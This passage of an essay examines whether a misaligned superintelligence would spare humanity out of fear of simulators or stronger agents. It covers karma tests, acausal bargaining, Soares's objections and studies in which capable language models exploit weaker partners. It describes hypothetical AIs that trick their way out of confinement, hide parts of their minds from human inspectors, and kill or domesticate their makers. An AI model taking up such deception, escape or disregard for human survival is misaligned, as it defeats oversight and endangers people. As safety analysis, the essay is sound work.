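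Another commenter doubted that humans could simulate the right AI. If it takes 100 binary digits to specify what a misaligned AI wants, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, far too many to simulate and pay. Matolcsi replied that each successful civilisation could pick AIs at random from the same range that real civilisations produce. An AI with some peculiar goal would then turn up as rarely among the simulated AIs as among the real ones, and the ratio would stay the same. Soares later conceded that his own version of this objection was wrong. He still thought that the whole scheme amounted to selling humans to aliens, who might want them for reasons of their own. (For his wider case against bargaining for safety, see *Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?*)

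### A test that even the strongest agent could not rule out

An AI might become convinced that humans could never have won anywhere, in which case *w* is zero and nobody will reward it. The forum post *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* is about such an agent, which believes it would have rivals only if mathematics and logic were different.

Simulators could edit the minds inside a simulation so that nobody thought of certain truths, and adjust what those minds observed so that their false theories always seemed to work, though they could not make two and two equal five. In one example, a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry rules the simulated world. Whenever the ladies reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators make it seem mathematically certain that magic exists. If one of the ladies notices a contradiction, the simulators rewind her thoughts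 and try again.

After a few years, the simulators take the wizards out of the simulation and tell them the truth. Those who showed some mercy to the weak receive a large amount of property in the outer world, while the cruel ones become ordinary citizens. The simulators avoid harsh punishment because they may be in a karma test themselves.

In a karma test, an agent can have what looks like a proof that it is first and still be wrong. This answers the backward induction on the donation ladder, where the first player kept her $2 because she knew that nobody was above her. The post proposes that an agent with such a proof set aside a billionth of the universe, or about ten trillion of the 10²² stars that the post estimates are within reach. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a test, this is worthwhile as long as the reward is worth more than a thousandth of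 what the agent appears to own. The post suggests that the reward could be worth vastly more, since the outer universe may be much larger than the simulated one.

A karma test comes closer to the sparing rule than the other two proposals. Matolcsi's simulators reward the survival of one species because they care about it, whereas the simulators in a karma test reward kindness to weaker agents in general. But an agent that cannot trust its own logic may not know what counts as a weaker agent. Matolcsi, replying to the post, asked whether it should protect octopuses or rocks, and why it should preserve existing agents instead of creating new ones. The post's author answered that the universe has room for all of them. Matolcsi thought there would soon be too little room if "agent" and "existing" could mean almost anything. He would start with a narrower bargain, between the winners of the AI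 race in worlds that diverged after the release of ChatGPT, and extend it to stranger partners later.

### Why would a civilisation that had won bother?

A reader of *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* objected that a civilisation powerful enough to run these tests would already be past the danger from AI that inspired them, and so would have no reason to invent them. The author replied that AI need not be the motive. In any conflict where one side fears total defeat, that side could gain by making the likely winner wonder whether somebody was testing it. The author added that some humans value "divine justice" for its own sake and would give up resources to see the merciful rewarded.

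Matolcsi admits that his motive may fade. After a million safe years, he might no longer want to give up ten good planets for people in another world, so he wants to commit now. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The commenter answered that people who wanted to fill the universe with as much value as possible would not consider any share negligible.

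Another reader advised against binding promises, because deals with unseen agents might expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi ended with a weaker promise, which applies only if humanity wins and he is alive to see it. He promised to remember how frightening the present was, argue for the scheme, and spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless some unknown objection comes up. A small minority could fund the whole scheme, as long as individuals in that future are free to spend their resources as they like.

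The AI does not have to be sure that anyone will keep the promise, but if it thinks the chance is one in two, the amounts in the table double. It would have more trouble deciding what the promise shows about other civilisations. Matolcsi published his post partly so that a future AI would find it and conclude that people in similar worlds had made similar plans. But an AI could discount a plan that people announced to influence it.

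### Could the machine wait and find out?

An AI could also keep humans alive until it was smart enough to work out who, if anyone, was simulating it, and then kill the humans if nobody was. Matolcsi tries to rule this out by having an AI forfeit the ten planets if it builds much smarter successors or starts to colonise space on a large scale before binding itself. An AI on a real Earth would therefore have to commit itself before it could learn whether the commitment was worthwhile, as 9-tsiak did.

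The commitment would have to survive every later improvement to the AI's mind. Matolcsi accepts that this may require the AI to solve the alignment problem for itself, but he thinks a sensible AI would want to do that anyway before building anything smarter. The simulators would give it as long as it needed.

A commenter pointed out that the AI would gain little by waiting until it could identify its simulators. Most of what it gives up by sparing humans comes before then, when it could otherwise kill them to secure its position or ruin the planet's surface to build industry faster. This is also a problem for the proposal, because the AI has to make its biggest sacrifices when it is worst at predicting what a distant civilisation would reward.

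### Does the reward create anything?

An updateless AI with linear utility counts paperclips across all the worlds that might have existed. Humans have to give it more than one planet in a world where they won to get one planet from it in a world where they lost. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argues that this is a zero-sum exchange, which leaves more paperclips overall and fewer happy humans. People who only wanted more copies of themselves to exist could make them directly with the resources they would otherwise give to the AI.

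Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for anyone who values each extra planet of happy people as much as the last, but he does not. He would rather have his friends and their children survive in the world where the AI wins than have a few more settled planets in the world where it loses. Many people probably feel the same, and they gain from the trade. The AI gains too, so both sides have a reason to trade even though the number of planets stays the same.

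*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes another possible gain. Nobody yet knows whether aligning an AI is easy or hard. If it is easy, humans win almost everywhere and machines get almost nothing. If it is hard, the reverse is true. If a machine and a human agreed in advance that the winner would leave something to the loser, both would get something either way. But a machine that has just taken over a planet already has strong evidence that the problem was hard. It would still want to keep the agreement only if it were updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing that evidence.

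### Simulators who prefer ruthlessness

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, since the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. The many-gods reply is that a different god might reward unbelief, or punish belief in Pascal's God, so the possible rewards could cancel out. The same problem arises with simulators. A victorious paperclip-maker could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for making paperclips. A simulator looking for an efficient servant might reject any machine that gave resources away.

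Suppose the machine values passing either kind of test as much as everything it owns, and sparing humans takes a millionth of what it owns. If it assigns a 0.5 per cent chance to a test of mercy, a 0.4999 per cent chance of a test of ruthlessness makes it indifferent. The two possibilities are therefore unlikely to cancel exactly, but that does not help humans much. The machine's decision depends almost entirely on which of its two guesses is larger, and slightly different guesses would turn the same argument into a reason to kill.

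A simulator might want the AI to spare humanity, or it might prefer ruthlessness. Turchin thinks these two possibilities are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humanity can still kill it later, but killing it is irreversible. This favours waiting, but only if the simulator who prefers ruthlessness is also willing to wait.

Matolcsi has a better reason to expect that simulators would offer more for sparing Earth than for destroying it. The rewards would take substantial resources, even if the simulations took few. Some humans would give ten planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI with linear utility would never give more than one planet to gain another. Such an AI would have little reason to offer more than humans to have Earth in particular destroyed. If it wanted a share of everything else owned by the AI deciding Earth's fate, that AI could trade the share away and still leave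 Earth alone.

This reply is weaker against simulators who care about something other than humans. One commenter suggested that an AI should then also worry about the superintelligent descendants of crows, whales or Neanderthals, each with its own idea of whom to protect. Matolcsi thought them much less likely to run such tests, because crows, for example, never feared that primates would take over the world or wished that someone had made the primates a better offer. His argument gives an AI a reason to consider its own makers first, if they feared it and wrote about their fear.

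Developers could try to teach an AI to believe in one particular simulator. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the world is a simulation that exists to train humanity. The simulation's owner sees even secret plans, and harm to humans makes the owner more likely to end the simulation and the AI with it. The AI would have no reason to resist when humans switched it off, because that would not end the simulation. The strength of the deterrent depends on how strongly the AI believes this account, and an AI that questioned it would have to compare this simulator with all the other possible simulators.

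## Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?

A superintelligence that met a stronger one would have a lot in common with it. Both could probably rewrite their own minds, predict other minds in detail and settle other stars, and humans can do none of these things. The scaling objection is that a rule that suits dealings between superintelligences need not cover humans, because two superintelligences may differ only in degree, while humans may be a different kind of agent.

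The machine could follow a rule with a floor, sparing every agent above a certain level and doing as it likes with the rest. If its superior uses the same floor and the machine is above it, the machine is safe and has given humans nothing. Dropping the floor helps the machine only if the superior might otherwise have set a floor that excludes it. Let *h* be the chance of that. The machine should then spare humans when

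*p* × *r* × *h* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is now the amount by which dropping its own floor makes such a superior more likely to drop its floor too. If being spared is worth a thousand times what the machine gives up, the chance of a superior is one in ten and *r* is a half, then *h* must exceed 2 per cent. It could be far lower if technology has a ceiling, since a mature machine would then be close to the level of any superior.

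According to the open alliance proposal, no cut-off is safe, because a stronger agent could always set a higher one. That is plausible if power increases smoothly from insects to the strongest superintelligence. But if there is one obvious jump in power, with humans below it and every superintelligence above it, a superintelligence could set its cut-off there without much fear.

The superintelligence cannot protect itself by setting the floor, the minimum strength an agent needs to be spared, just below its own strength. A stronger agent following the same rule, "Spare only those at least as strong as I am," would take everything the superintelligence has. To protect it, the floor must be a focal point, meaning a fixed level that agents of every rank would choose.

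### Where could the rule stop?

The rule could protect only agents able to reason about the bargain. Superintelligences would gain most from this limit, since they could take everything from weaker creatures and still count on one another. The limit is a natural focal point because it follows from the purpose of the arrangement. Oesterheld, for instance, proposes a compromise among the goals of "all collaborators", which gives no weight to the goals of anyone who never collaborates.

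It is unclear whether humans would qualify. A ten-year-old can understand Good's rule, and a few people have written papers about acausal trade. But most people have never heard of acausal trade, and fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected in his prisoner's dilemma. A machine that judged people individually might spare only some decision theorists.

A superior could also set a much harder test. It might think that an agent understands the bargain only if it can predict the other party's mind in detail, which the machine cannot do with its superior. To be safe, the machine should prefer an easy test, such as whether an agent can follow the rule once somebody explains it. Humans would pass that test and insects would fail it, so humans would not have to share with insects.

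Alexander's story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* limits the rule to species that could still produce a superintelligence. The rule helps those species and the machines they would build, but a machine that already exists gains nothing from it directly, so Older Brother has to use a threat. The limit is also a poor focal point, because nobody can say where potential ends. The story protects places with "the potential to form a sentient species", which might include a warm planet with only bacteria on it.

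The broadest rule is to spare anything that has preferences. Humans and animals benefit from it, and so does a machine that fears a far more advanced superior, since having goals may be all it has in common with that superior. The rule is simple enough to be a focal point, but it is unclear what counts as having preferences, since even a thermostat arguably prefers 20 degrees.

Even this rule might not protect 9-tsiak, which puts the chance that its simulated elder can feel anything at less than 0.02. A superior that protected only beings with feelings might judge 9-tsiak the same way. The alliance's author favours a version with no cutoff, in which each agent counts in proportion to the evidence that it is an agent. That would protect everyone in principle, though a strong agent could give the weakest a weight very close to zero.

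A selfish machine would choose the highest fixed line that it was sure to clear. The ability to redesign one's own mind might suit it better than any of these three lines, since every superintelligence probably has that ability and humans do not. If superintelligences agreed on this line, *h* would be close to zero and humans would get nothing. The machine would still have to worry that a far more advanced mind might care more about some other ability, which the machine could no more guess than a mosquito could guess that people value language.

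### Why the precursor clause may lapse

Older Brother's demand protects a species for the sake of the machine that species will build. Older Brother says it will act as if its choices could still determine whether it exists. That explains why it would punish a machine willing to kill its makers too early, but it gives Older Brother no reason to protect makers who have finished their work.

If the superintelligence on Earth applied the clause to humans because they might build a second superintelligence, it would have to let them build that rival. Stopping them would already break the clause, and killing them afterwards would do no further harm to the rival, since it could no longer exist.

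An updateless machine might have another reason to spare its makers, which the story does not use. People who foresaw that a machine would kill them would not build it. They are in the position of the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, with the machine as the traveller. But this reason depends on the makers being good at predicting what the machine will do. 9-tsiak's makers expected it to bring them prosperity, and it was soon thinking about weapons.

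### A rock marked "cooperate"

Nate Soares argues that humans would be very bad at predicting, and that decision theory therefore gives a superintelligence no reason to be generous to them. He starts with a variation on Newcomb's problem. Somebody puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another without trying to predict anything. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes, because their contents do not depend on her choice. In the usual version, where a predictor is right with probability *a*, taking one box is better if

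*a* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

so he needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A very weak link between her choice and his is enough, but there must be some link.

A functional decision theorist would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares thinks humans are usually in the position of the rock. Suppose they have locked up a machine that wants paperclips, and will release it in return for a promise of half the universe. (Soares expects that in practice it would trick its way out.) They inspect it, guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than what they would get from the next machine. They would also have released a dishonest machine that looked the same to them, and it would have kept the whole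 universe. The machine therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise unless humans can tell honest machines from dishonest ones.

Other superintelligences might be able to read parts of a machine's mind that humans cannot. Soares imagines a machine that hides a password in such a part. If an alien superintelligence finds the password and says it, the two cooperate, but the machine betrays anyone who cannot find it. Such a machine could cooperate reliably with other superintelligences and still kill the humans who built it.

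Humans would also have to describe what they wanted in terms the machine's mind uses, and check that no hidden part of that mind could later cancel the promise. Soares thinks people who could do all this could build a machine that wanted to help them in the first place.

This is a strong argument against a bargain between humans and the machine, but the sparing rule doesn't require the weak to give anything in return. As on Oesterheld's donation ladder, a giver's reason to give depends on whether her choice is linked to the choices of those above her. Humans would not have to know what the machine is thinking or match its decisions.

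Soares accepts that a functional decision theorist might cooperate with the rock in some circumstances. Suppose 10 per cent of its encounters are with rocks, and the rest are with agents that cooperate only if it would cooperate with both them and a rock. Under the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets $3 each time. One that defects against rocks gets $5 from each rock but only $1 from everyone else, an average of $1.40. Cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of its encounters.

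Soares doubts that the universe contains many agents this protective of rocks, weighted by how much they own. He also thinks that everything such agents could offer would probably not make up for giving humans half of the reachable universe. This second objection is much weaker against the sparing rule, which might require only a planet. Soares replies that even one star system could be turned into a great many paperclips, so the machine still needs a reason to give one up.

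His first doubt is more serious, because the machine can read its superior no better than humans can read the machine. If the machine spares humans because of a guess about the superior's policy, it would have spared them even if the superior had not intended to show mercy. The superior then has no more reason to reward the machine than the machine had to reward the people who let it out. The sparing rule avoids this problem only if the same reasoning produces both agents' decisions, or if the superior fears a superior of its own that protects rocks.

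### Do people trade with mosquitoes or buffalo?

Vinge thought human conduct might be evidence of how plausible the rule is, and people's treatment of animals is a rough test. People do not reliably trade with mosquitoes or buffalo, but writers disagree about why.

One forum essay argues that people do not hire ants because they cannot tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day. The essay's guess is that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 worth of food, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. A commenter elsewhere makes the same point about mosquitoes, which people would happily supply with cattle blood if the mosquitoes would agree to stop biting. A superintelligence could talk to humans, so it would not face this obstacle.

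Another commenter replied that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could trade with them. A superintelligence would have to kill humans only once, and could then use their land and energy indefinitely. The essay on ants also concedes that humans may eventually have nothing useful to offer an AI, whereas ants can still do things that people can't.

Better communication has not gotten most animals a better deal either. Dogs understand rewards, but people mainly own them and breed them to want what their owners want. One critic of the essay remarks that Lassie got a biscuit, however many millions her trainer earned. The Syrian wild ass was hard to manage, and people drove it to extinction once they had horses to ride. Buffalo had nothing to bargain with when hunters killed nearly all of North America's herds in the nineteenth century. The remaining herds live where people have decided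 to protect them.

However, the sparing rule is not a trade with the weak. A fairer test is whether people leave something to animals because they hope that a stronger being will do the same for them. Few seem to. People protect animals because they are fond of them, find them useful or worry about damage to nature. Many who believed that a god would judge them still ate animals, often because they thought the god allowed it. A machine could similarly conclude that a stronger agent would not require it to spare humans.

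This is only weak evidence about superintelligences, since most people have never considered the argument for the sparing rule. It would be more relevant to a machine that had been trained to imitate human writing and had picked up human habits of reasoning. Such a machine might find it easy to think of itself as the owner and of humans as the livestock.

### A billion insects for every human

If the rule does cover animals, humans would have to share. There are about 8 × 10⁹ humans and perhaps 10¹⁹ insects. If the machine divided what it reserved equally among them, humans would receive

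8 × 10⁹ / 10¹⁹ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under a billionth.

Suppose the machine reserves only as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. The table shows how many people the human share could keep alive if no energy were wasted and each person needed 100 watts, the figure implied by Yudkowsky's estimate for all human bodies.

| How many insects one human counts for | Human share of the reserve | People it could feed |
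|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 parts in 10 billion | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 8 parts in 10 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 million | 0.08 per cent | 1.4 trillion |

Each human would have to count as much as about 5,800 insects in dividing the reserve for everyone now alive to eat. Sharing with insects matters much less if the reserve is larger. One per cent of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is a billion stars, and dividing those equally among all individual humans and insects would still give humanity most of one star. But the usual argument for the sparing rule is that the machine has to give up very little, and a very small reserve would be useless if humans had to share it with so many insects.

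The machine doesn't have to divide the reserve between humans and insects, because they already live on the same planet and use the same sunlight. Leaving Earth alone would spare both, which is another advantage of protecting home territory. The machine might still have to settle conflicts between them, since farmers kill enormous numbers of insects. If it gave every creature equal protection, it would have to choose between leaving Earth alone and forbidding pesticides.

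Giving each individual an equal share would also reward digital agents for copying themselves, since even a weak one could make a trillion copies and claim a trillion shares. Stronger agents would probably prefer to divide shares by species or territory, which would give humans much more, or by power, which would give them much less.

Soares raises a similar problem about distant sympathisers who might offer the machine resources to spare humans. They could use those resources for countless other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over "giant gold obelisks". Fear of a stronger agent narrows what the machine might spare to weaker agents, but the weakest are by far the most numerous.

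### What happens when bargainers are unequal?

There is no direct evidence about how superintelligences treat weaker agents, but researchers have made language models of different abilities negotiate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The models divided items, bargained over treaties or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers varied the models' ability, how many took part (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. They measured ability partly with ratings based on which of two answers people preferred.

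More capable models created more value for the group, but they also took more of it from weaker partners. According to Zhang and colleagues, the change from fair to exploitative play happens within the range of current leading models. Treaty bargaining held up better than the other two games when players differed in ability. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capable models did not always do better when competition was intense.

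A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation against standards of fairness. It uses the Nash solution for items and diplomatic accords, and for shared projects a rule under which each party contributes according to how much it benefits. It finds the clearest exploitation in the games about items and accords, which is in some tension with the finding that treaties cope best with unequal ability. Its early results with more than two players suggest that stronger models can keep their advantage, and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions and using focal points. If superintelligences did the same, humans could face a coalition that had agreed to spare only agents above a level of ability that humans don't reach.

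Other experiments suggest that greater general ability does not always bring greater bargaining power. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analyses 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Knowing which company made each model was a more reliable guide to who gained from whom than knowing how the models ranked in ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to bargain gained more than twice as much as far larger general-purpose models.

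All of these models needed their partners to agree, and none could destroy a partner and take everything. They also had no reason to think that an unseen, stronger agent might treat them as they treated weaker ones. So the experiments give some reason to expect that a more capable agent will use an advantage if nothing restrains it, but they do not test whether fear of a stronger one would restrain it.

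### When would the strong hold back?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans would still leave them something. In his model, the superintelligence wants zinc for making paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If humans can punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they are too weak to punish theft but can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence, it takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would drive them away.

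If humans have nowhere to go, the superintelligence can still gain more by taxing them every year than by robbing them once. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who now have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing them moderately. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a unit next year, as a fraction of the value of a unit now. Taxation is better when

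*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, suppose taking everything yields 100 tonnes of zinc now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxation yields 30 a year. The superintelligence should choose taxation if *δ* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live for a very long time. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and it is impatient.

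Thompson's last case is a superintelligence that has only one chance to take anything. Even then, it could not take zinc that nobody has mined, so humans could threaten to produce only what they need to live on. The superintelligence might then pay them in advance to produce more.

All this assumes that human work is worth having. Suppose the superintelligence could seize the mines and run them with its own machines, getting 50 tonnes a year. It would then get more than the 30 tonnes from taxation every year, including the first. A more patient superintelligence would have a stronger reason to replace people, since it would care more about the later years.

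Thompson replies that humans could remain useful even if the superintelligence were better at everything, because its computing power might be more valuable for other work, such as interstellar engineering. This is a good reason to employ people who are already there, but a weaker one for keeping them if their land and energy could support more productive machines. Roughly the same thing happened to the wild ass when people had horses.

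Thompson's argument and the sparing rule could therefore matter at different times. A superintelligence that still depends on human labour has a reason to keep people alive whether or not it fears anyone. Once it no longer needs that labour, fear of a stronger agent would have to be enough by itself to make it spare them.

### What would it mean to be spared?

A machine could follow the rule literally and still leave humans with very little. Soares thinks it might scan people's brains before killing them and store the scans in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. The scans would preserve everything about those people that the machine thought it could sell. The aliens might then give the people in the scans somewhere to live.

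Thompson argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education where these increased what enslaved people produced, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. A machine following the sparing rule would not need people to produce anything, so it would have no reason to enslave or educate them.

Humans might instead live as dogs do, comfortable and perhaps loved, while the machine bred or altered them until they wanted the life it gave them. One participant in the discussion about dogs thought even this would be a good outcome compared with the other things an indifferent AI might do.

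The ending of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* looks much more like self-rule. In 2114, people live in small towns among forests and govern their own affairs. The superintelligence refuses to answer most of their questions so that they can enjoy solving problems themselves. But the stars they see are fake, and the superintelligence has chosen the limits of their world and hidden those limits from them.

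The sparing rule gives the machine some reason to offer generous terms, because it must consider what it would want from its own superior. A machine that wants paperclips could make none if its superior stored it as a file, and it would be no better off if its superior changed it to want something else. It would want to keep its goals and some territory to pursue them in. If its choices are evidence of its superior's choices, it should let humans keep their own goals and some territory too. It would mind losing its weapons much less, because it could still make paperclips without them. So it could let humans govern themselves on Earth while forbidding them to build weapons or another superintelligence. Humans would have most of what people ordinarily call freedom, but they could not enforce the terms.
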